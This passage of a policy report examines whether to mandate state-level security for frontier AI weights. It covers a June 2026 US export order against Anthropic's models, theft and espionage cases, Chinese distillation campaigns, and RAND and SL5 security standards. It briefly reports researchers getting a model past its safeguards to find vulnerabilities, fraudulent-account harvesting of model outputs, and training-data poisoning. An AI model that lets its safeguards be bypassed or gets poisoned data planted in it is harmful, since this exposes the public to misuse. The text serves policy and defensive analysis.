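Aschenbrenner connects a government project more closely to security. In "The Project", another chapter of his 2024 series, he predicted that the government would have one by 2027 or 2028, because no start-up could safely handle superintelligence. He doesn't expect literal nationalisation. He thinks the labs would join more or less voluntarily, perhaps through defence contracts or a joint venture with the cloud companies. He compares this to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. But he also expects a few hundred core researchers to move to a secure site, so working there would resemble working at a national laboratory, even though the project's ownership would resemble a defence contractor's.

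His other reason is political. If one organisation is going to control a decisive military technology, he would rather it answered to an elected government, with its courts and chain of command, than to a chief executive. This argument doesn't depend on the risk of spying, so it would still apply if private companies reached SL5 on their own.

*America's Superintelligence Project*, a 2025 report by Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who co-wrote the State Department plan, examined what a national superintelligence project would need. It concluded that existing data centres were badly exposed to spying and sabotage, and warned that builders might be unable to upgrade new sites later. A government that took over the companies would get the same data centres, so ownership alone would not make the weights safer.

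Belfield prefers a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. Its members would start with a pilot, increase investment if the pilot worked, and then bring in the remaining frontier projects at heavily secured sites. Access to advanced chips would give companies a reason to join. He thinks the partnership would be more legitimate and less open to misuse than a project run by large technology companies or one country.

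Belfield also made an argument based on cost, estimating in 2024 that a leading training run in 2030 could use 10,000 times the computing power of GPT-4 and require hundreds of billions of dollars, which almost no company could afford. This argument has been weaker since Anthropic's stock market listing in November. The listing does not affect the security argument, because money does not give a company access to classified intelligence.

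Others want public ownership because they distrust the companies' owners. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that "can't be left in the hands of oligarchs". Public ownership would answer that objection even if the government's security were poor. Justifying it as a defense against theft would require separate evidence that the government could guard the models better than the companies do.

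### The case against a single project

Free-market critics reject government control on principle. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues that every major technological revolution eventually produces calls for central management or public ownership in the name of safety, security or sharing wealth, and that AI is the latest example. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026), Gibbons argues that comparing AI to nuclear weapons is misdirecting AI policy.

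The research group Forethought makes a narrower argument that does not depend on distrust of regulation in general. In "Should there be just one western AGI project?", Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson expected a single project to reduce racing between Western companies, but they were unsure how it would affect the race with China. Their main worry was that a single project would concentrate power. They tentatively concluded that merging the Western projects would probably be a mistake.

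When there are several developers, their products compete, outsiders can compare their models, and an employee who objects to a project can leave for a rival. A merger would remove these checks. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar argued in 2025 that AI could weaken another check. Anyone trying to seize power has always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, but AI systems doing those jobs would not refuse.

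The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gives this fear a concrete basis. Anthropic could refuse the military's terms because it owned its models, so the military had to negotiate. If a national laboratory had owned the weights, the contractor running it would have had little power to refuse.

A single project has a security advantage because there are fewer places to attack. Suppose five developers have comparable models, and each has a 10 percent chance of losing its weights to a state in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one loses them is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. A single project would be safer if its risk stayed below that figure. But an attacker could concentrate all its effort on the project, and a successful attack would expose every developer's methods at once. The benefit therefore depends on how much stronger the government's defences would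 be than the developers'.

A mandate could capture much of the benefit of a merger without merging the companies, by bringing every developer up to the same standard. Defenders of a single project would have to show that the government couldn't secure several companies as well as it could secure one. That claim is more plausible at SL5 than at SL4, because the government might be able to build only one or two sites suitable for SL5.

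### The order against Anthropic in June 2026

In June 2026 the government took control of who could use two of Anthropic's models, though it owned no part of the company. Anthropic had released the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers then found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and that in one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

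On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which lets the department tell one company that it needs a licence without writing a general rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The department also threatened criminal charges in the letter, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

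Lutnick relied on a section of the 2018 export control law that covers emerging technologies, and on a rule against exports that might reach foreign military-intelligence services. Mayer Brown considers several parts of this theory new. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. The military-intelligence rule covers only particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the order applied to people from every foreign country.

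The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reported an official's claim that the company's response to the vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the finding narrow. The company later reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an interest in that result, though it also said that CAISI's researchers considered both its old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

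Four House members, two from each party, questioned the order on 18 June. They asked whether the department had followed the public notice process that the 2018 law requires, who would decide when to restore access, and whether other companies' models had the same abilities (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They requested answers by 26 June.

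On that day Lutnick sent a second letter, which let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 and restored access to it for Anthropic's foreign employees. The letter did not cover Fable. OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. OpenAI's case matters because the company restricted access without having received an order.

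The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. According to DW, which cites a letter seen by Reuters, Anthropic promised to detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could restore the controls if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed. Anthropic also offered officials early access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside government testers, and a share of its computing power for government research.

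During the dispute, Anthropic still owned the weights, but officials decided who could use the models and which Anthropic employees could work with them. For those 18 days, the company was more like a utility or a defence contractor than an ordinary regulated firm. The reported terms did not require better protection for the weights, so a government can take control of a model's release without making its weights harder to steal.

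The episode also weakens the claim that rejecting a mandate would keep the state out, because it happened when Congress had passed no security duty. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". A law that set out the grounds for blocking a release, the evidence required and a right of appeal might leave officials less freedom than they used in June.

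Woodward and Rogoyski note that the order also left businesses and government users in allied countries without access, with no warning and no remedy under their contracts. An ally deciding whether to share intelligence or money with an American-led project would have reason to ask for a guarantee of access first.

### How a security duty could lead further

A security duty could shift control to the government gradually, in five steps.

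1. Congress requires developers to withstand state attackers. Each company pays for its own defences, and inspectors check them.
2. The companies need classified warnings and vetted staff, so the government starts to decide who can fill sensitive posts.
3. SL5 proves too hard for a private company, so it moves its most dangerous model to a site that the government has built. Officials now control who enters.
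4. The weights sit on an isolated network. Serving customers means running copies outside it, and officials have to approve each exception. In practice, they decide on release.
5. The company can no longer sell its best model widely and comes to depend on government contracts. Officials can ask for rights over the weights as a condition of the next one.

No step makes the next one inevitable. If the law requires only SL4, the company can keep its models in its own data centres, so the process could end after step 2. If it requires SL5, steps 3 and 4 are likely unless engineers find a way to serve customers securely from private sites. The fear of state control is therefore much better founded for an SL5 mandate than for an SL4 one.

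Nuclear power shows that owners can remain in charge under strict security rules. American reactors have armed guards, screened staff and federal inspectors based on site, yet many belong to private companies. But a rule dating from the 1960s makes the state, not reactor owners, responsible for defending against attacks by foreign governments. An SL4 or SL5 mandate would give that responsibility to the company, so the nuclear industry's experience is weaker evidence that owners would remain in charge under such a mandate.

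Legal limits on state control apply mainly to open seizure. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War. The Defense Production Act once let presidents requisition property, but that power lapsed in 1953. The 1948 draft law still lets a president take over a plant that refuses certain military orders, though the government would have to persuade a court that the law covers a trained model.

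The Constitution also requires the government to pay for property it takes. The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable* gives Anthropic's June valuation as $965 billion. Buying the whole company at that price would have cost more than a hundred times what the government paid for its Intel stake.

Conditions that a company consents to are harder to challenge in court than seizures, and the later steps above all depend on the company's consent. In a 1984 case about the chemical company Monsanto, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property that the government must pay for if it takes them. But Monsanto had no such claim over data it submitted to get a pesticide approved when the law had already warned that the government could disclose it. By the same reasoning, a developer that accepted a licence with clear terms might lose its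 right to compensation for what those terms took away.

Lawsuits can also come too late. One of Anthropic's customers, the legal technology company Legion LegalTech, sued over the June order, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. According to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, it dropped the case once access returned. The suit did not settle whether the order was lawful, so the department could rely on the same theory again.

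Congress could build stronger limits into a mandate. It could confine the regulator to how a company stores and handles weights, and bar it from using security findings to influence what a model may be used for. It could let the government reject a job applicant only for specified reasons, such as links to a foreign intelligence service, and give the applicant an appeal. For models in government-built facilities, Congress could guarantee that the company still owns them and can remove the weights once it has a secure place to put them.

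A later Congress could repeal these limits. In 1946 the Atomic Energy Act gave the government a monopoly on the materials used in nuclear weapons and the plants that made them. In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own reactors under licence, partly so that American industry could compete with foreign programmes. In 1964 it let them own the fuel.

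## How much theft a mandate could prevent

No state is publicly confirmed to have stolen a frontier model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no publicly documented weight theft of any kind as of December 2025, and none appears to have come to light in the year since. However, somebody leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online in March 2023, soon after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In publicly known breaches, attackers took other things, such as documents, emails and staff discussions. Chinese companies have also copied models by collecting their answers.

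### Breaches and prosecutions

The best-documented case is that of Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors alleged that he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files covered Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer for training models. Press accounts of the charges do not mention model weights.

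While still at Google, Ding founded a Chinese company that proposed to build such systems. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that he circulated a document about Google's platform saying "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors also alleged that he had an intern use his Google badge to make it seem he was at the office while he was in China.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026). Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that on 20 August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts because he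 found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government.

Chhabria let the trade-secret counts stand and on 1 September sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

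Ding applied to a Chinese government talent programme only in late 2023, months after the uploads. His case is therefore better evidence of how easily an insider can take secrets than of theft on a state's orders. It also shows how little criminal law deters such theft, since the standard sentencing range was zero to six months.

In the second case, which The New York Times reported in July 2024, a hacker had entered an internal forum where OpenAI's staff discussed the design of their technology. The breach happened in early 2023, and the hacker did not reach the systems that held the models. OpenAI told its employees in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

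A state was certainly behind the third case. Microsoft disclosed in January 2024 that hackers working for Russian foreign intelligence had been reading its senior executives' email since late November. They got in by guessing the password of an old test account that lacked multifactor authentication. Two months later, Microsoft said the hackers had used information from the emails to access some of its source code.

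### Copying through outputs

The largest documented copying of American models required no break-in. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting answers from its Claude models to train their own. They allegedly used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could also reach.

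In September the NSA, CISA and the FBI named the same three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies said that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy and that it happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". That is a weaker charge than saying the Chinese government directed it, so even the American government has not described the distillation as a state operation.

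Whether distillation counts as theft is also in dispute. According to the Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, distillation is not illegal and cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities. When American officials raised the issue in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments.

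Some of the accusations also lack public evidence. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* describes reports that the two companies trained their latest models on answers from OpenAI's flagship model. The reports rest largely on anonymous sources, and nobody has published the server logs or account records that would confirm them. Moonshot has previously denied developing its models through distillation.

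A developer that sells access to its model could meet SL5 and still lose capabilities through harvesting. The defences against this are identity checks, account limits and software that detects harvesting. Anthropic said early evidence suggested that its new safeguards had cut the data harvested by 90 to 99 percent. According to sources cited by IBTimes UK, the Chinese labs then turned to OpenAI, whose defences were looser. If the sources are right, a rule binding every developer would work better than separate efforts. But the rule would have to cover customer access, which the FRONTIER Act's clause on the transfer of nonpublic weights does not.

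### Which cases weight security would have stopped

| Case | What left the company | Would strong weight security have stopped it? | Defence aimed at this route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, 2022–23 | Files on chips and supercomputers | Only if the company applied the same staff controls to other secrets | Monitoring of staff and of file transfers |
| OpenAI forum, 2023 | Staff discussions of designs | No | Sharing research only with those who need it |
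| Microsoft email, 2023–24 | Executives' email, then source code | Only if the basic controls covered every account | Multifactor authentication |
| LLaMA leak, 2023 | Model weights | No, because outsiders already held copies | Limits on who receives copies |
| Distillation, 2024–26 | Models' answers | No | Checks on customers and their usage |

The table doesn't show that weight security is useless. Ding uploaded files for nearly a year, and prosecutors first charged him 22 months after he started. An engineer with similar access to weights might have copied the weights instead. SL3's limits on staff access are meant to prevent this.

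The Microsoft case also supports a mandate, because the attackers belonged to one of the most capable intelligence services in the world but got in through a forgotten test account, a gap that an SL1 measure would have closed. A law that achieved only SL2 or SL3 across the whole company would therefore prevent some state attacks. It would need to cover more than the servers holding the weights, since the test account would otherwise fall outside it.

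### What the lack of known weight thefts proves

The lack of publicly known weight thefts would be strong evidence that none had happened only if thefts usually became public. If, for illustration, developers detect half of all weight thefts and disclose a fifth of those, each theft has a 10 percent chance of becoming public. If three thefts had happened independently, the chance of hearing about none of them would be 0.9³, or about 73 percent. If 20 had happened, it would be about 12 percent. On these numbers, the lack of known thefts is weak evidence against a few thefts but stronger evidence against many.

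Nobody knows what share of thefts is detected or disclosed. The OpenAI case shows that a company can keep a breach quiet for more than a year without breaking any obvious rule. Ding left a trail in his employer's systems, which a foreign intelligence service would try to avoid doing. The public record therefore probably overstates the share of thefts committed by careless insiders.

The distillation campaigns also suggest that the companies the agencies named did not have up-to-date stolen weights. A company that already had the weights of Claude or GPT would have much less reason to open thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the models' answers. The campaigns are weaker evidence about China's intelligence services, which might keep a stolen model for their own use. The American agencies might also know of a theft and keep it classified.

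Supporters of a mandate can't use the lack of reported thefts as evidence either, since there would also be no reports if no state had tried. They have to argue from what states have done to other targets and from what a stolen model would be worth.

### Why ideas are harder to hold than files

The forum breach and most of Ding's files involved know-how, which is the subject of RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal an insight. Most also apply to weights, but six are new, including eavesdropping on or watching staff, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, getting employees to reveal information in conversation, and learning from former employees.

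Size explains much of the difference. If SL4's cap on data leaving the weight store were one megabyte per second, a one-terabyte weight file would take more than 11 days to copy out, giving defenders time to notice. The same cap would delay a two-page memo by less than a hundredth of a second, and a researcher who remembers the memo could pass on its contents without using the network.

RAND found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend, so a company cannot assume that only its minor ideas are hard to protect. Releasing a product also reveals some insights. Once customers could use models that reason at length before answering, rivals knew the approach worked, and no security rule could have hidden that.

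The twenty specialists RAND consulted judged several routes to theft feasible even for amateurs, including exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and former employees. These routes succeed mainly because of the defender's mistakes. The specialists considered gathering intelligence from people the most serious threat, especially from staff who disclose information in casual conversation or conference talks. They also raised the newer problem that a company's internal AI assistant, if it can read the whole codebase, may reveal restricted work to employees who have no right to see it.

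RAND proposes compartmentalisation, which means dividing research so that few people know all of it. Each of the five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) adds to the ones below it, and a company must also protect its weights to an appropriate level.

| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Software that detects intrusions on key computers |
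| ISL2 | Opportunistic professionals | Sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it; exit procedures for leavers |
| ISL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Formal compartments; monitoring for unusual staff behaviour; controls on copying files |
| ISL4 | Routine state operations | Encryption that separates compartments; travel rules; screening on leaving secure rooms |
| ISL5 | Top-priority state operations | No one working in two of the top compartments; no remote work; living quarters on site |

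ISL3 would probably have made Ding's uploads much harder, since it includes the kind of controls he evaded. At ISL4, a spy planted by a state should be able to reach only one area of research, which would limit the damage but not prevent the theft. Some of RAND's specialists with backgrounds in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that shielded and soundproofed rooms were worth the cost, while most of those with intelligence backgrounds thought the rooms were essential against states.

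A mandate that covers only model weights would leave out algorithmic methods, which may be worth more to some states. RAND's figures on algorithmic progress imply that a developer whose methods are a year behind needs about three times as many chips for the same result. Stolen methods would therefore help a country that cannot buy enough chips. But their value fades once others discover them independently, which RAND thinks can take anywhere from weeks to years.

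### What a stolen model is worth

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so a thief gains only what the stolen model can do beyond the best open one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best open models about a year behind the best closed ones, using an index from the research group Epoch AI. If the lag has since fallen to about four months, as Epoch estimated in May 2026, a state that waited that long could legally download a model comparable to the one it might have stolen.

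A stolen copy also goes out of date. With a four-month lag, the thief's advantage disappears after four months unless it steals again, so lasting access to a developer's systems would be more useful to a state than a single theft. By the earlier calculation, a mandate that slowed American labs by 10 percent would help preserve a four-month lead over China only if it made a theft that erased the lead more than 30 percentage points less likely each year.

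Supporters of a mandate answer that the average lag of open models behind closed ones can hide a large gap in the abilities that matter most. In British and American tests in July 2026, Kimi K3 did much worse than the best closed models on the hardest hacking tasks. A state that wanted a model as good at hacking as the best closed ones could not have downloaded one.

Theft also gives a state the weights immediately, perhaps before the developer has released the model, and lets it remove the safeguards. Being able to remove safeguards is an advantage over buying access, but only a small one over downloading an open model, because a state can remove that model's safeguards just as easily.

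A state could also use stolen weights to rehearse attacks in private on a model that American companies and agencies rely on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that attackers may use open models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, since nobody is monitoring their experiments. No open model fully replaces the exact weights for this purpose, so the stolen copy stays useful for as long as the targets keep using that model, regardless of the open-weight lag.

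The lag also matters more if AI speeds up AI research. If a model lets a lab work three times as fast, a state that gets it four months early would make a year's progress in those months, a gain of eight months. It could then use the improved models to go faster still. This assumes the state has enough chips to run thousands of copies of the model. The United States said on 16 November that it would further tighten China's access to chips. A state with few chips would gain less, though a stolen model could still help it use them better.

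Finally, the four-month gap may not last. If the American agencies are right that distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, those companies' open models trail so closely partly because they learn from American ones. Safeguards like Anthropic's would then widen the gap, as would a decision by developers to keep their best models for internal use or vetted partners. Either change would make the weights more valuable to a state and leave it fewer other ways to get the same abilities. Poorly defended weights that were not worth stealing in 2026 could become worth stealing within a year or two, and the defences would take longer than that to build.

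## Whether companies can meet the standard, when, and at what cost

How long the defences take to build depends on the security level. In 2024, RAND described SL2 as mostly good industry practice, applied everywhere without blind spots. Its specialists largely agreed on what SL2 should include but disagreed about some details of SL3. SL4 is a bigger change because a company can no longer trust ordinary software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. It needs specialised equipment there and may have to set up its data centres differently. RAND expected SL4 to reduce productivity and convenience considerably more than the lower levels.

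RAND judged SL5 impossible at the time because it did not think products then on sale could defend an internet-connected system against a determined state. Companies would first have to develop some of the equipment, such as a device that holds model weights in a tamper-resistant box and allows only a few kinds of operation on them, as a hardware security module does for a bank's encryption keys. RAND left out measures that needed new research or might prove infeasible, so most of the remaining work was engineering. According to SecurityWeek's summary of the report, the necessary measures could take five years to put in place, or until 2029 if counted from 2024.

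The specialists overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next step. It would keep the weights encrypted until they reached the isolated part of the chip, and the owner's system would send the key only after checking a cryptographic report of the code running there. RAND thought it feasible in the near term but not ready for production in 2024. Irregular, a security company that published a white paper on the subject with Anthropic, presents it as one promising part of a larger system for protecting weights.

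Two years later, experts still listed this hardware as a priority. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 specialists from industry, government and research to rank what the field most needed. The specialists ranked confidential computing fourth in importance and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI labs, so readers have reason to be wary of its calls for more testing, but less so of its list of missing hardware.

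RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that an SL5 site for running finished models can be built today with proven technology, which changes one part of RAND's 2024 verdict. The design uses one-way links, which physically let data travel in only one direction, and mathematical proofs that key components behave as specified. The site would run fixed software, have few outside connections and admit few people. RAND recommends such sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It also urges others to begin detailed design and prototyping, so its conclusion is an engineering judgement that no working site has yet confirmed. The conclusion does not cover training, and a spy could steal a model from the site where it was trained.

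### What the SL5 draft asks for

The draft SL5 standard covers training as well. Thiergart and colleagues published it in March 2026 for a non-profit task force that includes about 100 technical specialists from frontier labs, government and data-centre companies. The people they thank include OpenAI's chief information security officer (CISO), Anthropic's deputy CISO and a former NSA cybersecurity director, though they do not necessarily endorse the whole document.

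The task force wants a lab to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. This first version therefore covers only the work that has to start years ahead, such as constructing buildings, ordering chips and setting up a vetting programme. It adds 43 controls, in ten families, to NIST's SP 800-53, the standard US catalogue of security controls. For example, the catalogue requires two people to approve any action an organisation considers sensitive. The draft applies this rule to operations on weights and requires one of the two to be in the most heavily vetted tier of staff. A company would also need most of the ordinary controls from existing high-security baselines, which later versions will specify.

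The controls serve six main purposes.

| Purpose | Main requirements | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate the site | No connection to outside networks; shielded, normally windowless rooms with interlocking doors | Whether encrypted links between sites can withstand a state |
| Trust the hardware | AI chips that protect data even from the computer that houses them, and run only approved code | Whether such chips will be available in time |
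| Limit outgoing data | A hardware cap on the data leaving the systems that hold weights | How low to set the cap |
| Divide the work | Weights in small enclaves, with other research outside them | Whether training spread across several sites can continue |
| Vet the staff | Five tiers of screening, monitoring and access | Whether a private company's vetting is enough |
| Check what comes in | Inspection of suppliers and components; screening of outside data | Whether anyone can reliably detect poisoned data |

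The enclaves would change researchers' work most. Anyone who wants to train or examine a protected model has to send code into an enclave, and the code must first be tested and cryptographically signed. Researchers cannot experiment interactively inside the enclave. They can work more freely in the rest of the isolated network, where AI models may also run experiments in confined machines. That network can include offices in a city such as San Francisco, if the company builds them to the same standard. This would ease a problem Thiergart raised in 2025, when she said that frontier engineers did not want to move to the desert.

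The cap on outgoing data would be a bigger problem for serving customers than for research. For a thief to need at least a year to copy a one-terabyte model through the enclave's outgoing link, the cap would have to be about 32 kilobytes a second, or roughly 5,000 words a second and 450 million words a day. Several thousand researchers could work within that limit, but ten million customers who each received 500 words a day would need about 11 times as much.

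Thiergart and colleagues avoid the problem of serving customers by designing mainly for a lab that is close to automating its own AI research. Such a lab might earn more by using its best model internally than by selling access to it. A company that depends on subscriptions could not put its main product on this network, though it could isolate an internal model and sell weaker ones. Even for the intended lab, the defences might not be ready before the systems they are meant to protect. The draft notes that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028.

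Chips are a harder constraint than buildings. In Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory protection depends on the processor of the computer that houses them, and the commercial designs are not meant to resist physical attack. Chip makers have to include the missing features before they finalise a design, so a buyer must ask for them years in advance. One lab might struggle to persuade a chip maker to add them, but a law that announced the requirement for every covered developer would give the chip maker a larger and more certain market.

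The staffing rules come as close to government vetting as Thiergart and colleagues think a private company can. Every employee would fill in a private version of the questionnaire used for security clearances. The company would repeat its checks every 18 months for the lowest tier of staff and every 13 months for the highest, whose members would also accept restrictions on later jobs. Two people from the highest tier would have to be present in the protected rooms. The draft does not settle how to screen foreign nationals to an equivalent standard, or whether privacy laws in California and Illinois would permit the monitoring.

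Screening outside data is the weakest part. A model learns from huge amounts of text and code written by strangers, and some of it may include material planted to corrupt the model. The draft requires companies to isolate and screen this data, but says the best available methods are insufficient against sophisticated attackers. A company could therefore comply with a prescriptive rule copied from the draft and remain exposed. Nobody knows how to comply with an outcome-based rule that requires keeping poisoned data out.

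The government's own standards are at an earlier stage. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), an initial public draft issued in July, identifies threats and gaps and gives basic recommendations. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a law firm's alert, notes that the draft treats security as a responsibility shared by the data centre's operator, its users and the model's owner, but puts most emphasis on the operator. Developers often rent their computing, so a mandate on developers alone would work only if they could get data-centre operators to comply. The programme of a workshop on data-centre security that NIST (2026) held in July included talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a framework from CAISI, but NIST has not necessarily adopted any of them.

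The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* explains why existing rules don't fully carry over to AI. Some monitoring tools that work in an office may be infeasible at the volume of data in an AI cluster. Outside classified settings, data-centre standards rarely require enough protection against signals that leak from equipment. The think tank recommends starting from a proven baseline and adding what AI needs, as the SL5 task force has done.

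### Where developers stand

Outsiders have to rely on estimates by people who work with the companies. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier labs were between SL2 and SL3, though some seemed to her much lower. She added that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own machines and laptops. RAND's SL2 allows weights only on servers, so a lab that permitted this had not fully met SL2.

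Her estimate is informal and 19 months old, and the labs may have improved since. She also co-leads an effort to persuade labs to do more. In their 2026 report on protecting algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that most frontier developers might already be taking many of the lower-level measures, though they had not checked each company.

Gekker and colleagues conclude that the AI industry has yet to adopt systematic security practices, and that the labs face state threats no company can handle alone. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, says the data centres now being built are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. Many of them will be outside the West, where IAPS considers them especially vulnerable. None of these judgements assigns a security level to a particular company, but they all suggest that most developers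 had not yet reached SL4.

The companies' published safety policies are a poor substitute for such estimates. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 of them against risk-management practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. But the scores measure written commitments, which may not match practice, according to the study. A company could have good security and a vague policy, or the reverse.

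### Whether "state-proof" is a meaningful target

AI safety researchers often say that the most capable models will need "state-proof" security. One definition is an 80 to 90 percent chance that China would fail to steal the weights over two years, even if the theft were among its top three cyber priorities in a given year. People who use this definition consider it roughly equivalent to SL5. They would want it in place by the time AI makes AI research ten times faster, and something stronger soon afterwards, since an even larger effort might follow.

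This target is demanding but falls well short of "proof". If the risk is the same every year, an 80 percent chance of keeping the weights secure for two years means about an 11 percent chance of theft in any one year and a 43 percent chance over five years. If the two-year chance of keeping them secure were 90 percent, the five-year chance of theft would be 23 percent.

The definition is also stricter than SL5. RAND asks only that a company could plausibly claim to stop "most" top-priority operations, and 60 in 100 would count as most. A statute that referred to SL5 would therefore require less than these researchers have in mind.

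Sceptics reply that no one can provide even 80 percent protection for two years to a file that computers use every day. They argue that RAND's measures would not achieve it, partly because the list omits some standard methods of espionage, and that the only sure defence is not to create the target. They also expect companies to refuse the isolation and supply-chain rules. In their experience of high-security work, organisations that learn what real assurance requires tend to install something much weaker and call it equivalent.

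Supporters of the target have no direct evidence for their position. If the government tested a site with attacks as strong as a real top-priority operation, 14 in a row would have to fail before the testers could say, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than one in five would succeed. Nobody will run 14 such tests, so any figure like 80 percent will remain expert judgement, and the experts already disagree.

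The sceptics make a strong case against promising to keep the weights safe, but a weaker one against building the defences at all. To steal the weights from a company at SL4, a leading state would have to use one of its few top-priority operations, which it could then not use elsewhere. Thiergart, who is more hopeful than the sceptics about SL5, likewise claims that defenders can at least force attackers to use far more resources.

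If theft remains possible at SL5, someone also has to plan how to respond to it. The sceptics would give this planning more attention than prevention, but they doubt that companies will do it, because a company would have to admit that its defences will probably fail. A legislator who takes them seriously could require companies to plan for a theft as well as defend against one.

### What the defences cost

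The largest published figure is still Nevo's estimate of tens of billions of dollars for full-scale SL5 sites. It covers building whole facilities, and he gives no breakdown. For a company that already planned to build a data centre, the relevant cost is only the difference between a secure one and an ordinary one, which his estimate does not show.

There is better evidence on the cost of opening late. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that a one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt data centre in the United States more than $500 million over its life, or more than 5 percent of its total value. The estimate covers delays from permits and power connections, but a delay for shielding would also leave the site idle.

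*Confidential AI*, by the analyst firm Creative Strategies, reports that customers in regulated industries have paid 20 to 30 percent more for confidential computing than for ordinary computing. The firm calls this a working estimate that it is still tracing to actual prices. The premium also reflects what sellers can charge, so a developer that owned its chips might pay much less.

Lost research speed is the hardest item to estimate. Aschenbrenner's 10 percent was a supposition. RAND's specialists disagreed most about the measures they expected to hurt productivity. Some wanted to cut the number of people with authorised access to weights to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or infeasible. They also disagreed about whether capping outgoing data would badly disrupt legitimate work. Thiergart said in 2025 that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of American insider-threat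 programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI labs, but gave no number.

Prices for certifying defence contractors would be a poor guide too, because inspecting a training cluster is very different from inspecting a contractor's network.

The table shows how these items might add up for a developer that builds a $10 billion campus and spends $4 billion a year on research there. Every percentage and running cost in it is an assumption except Carnegie's 5 percent a year, which the table applies to the price of the campus to estimate the cost of opening late.

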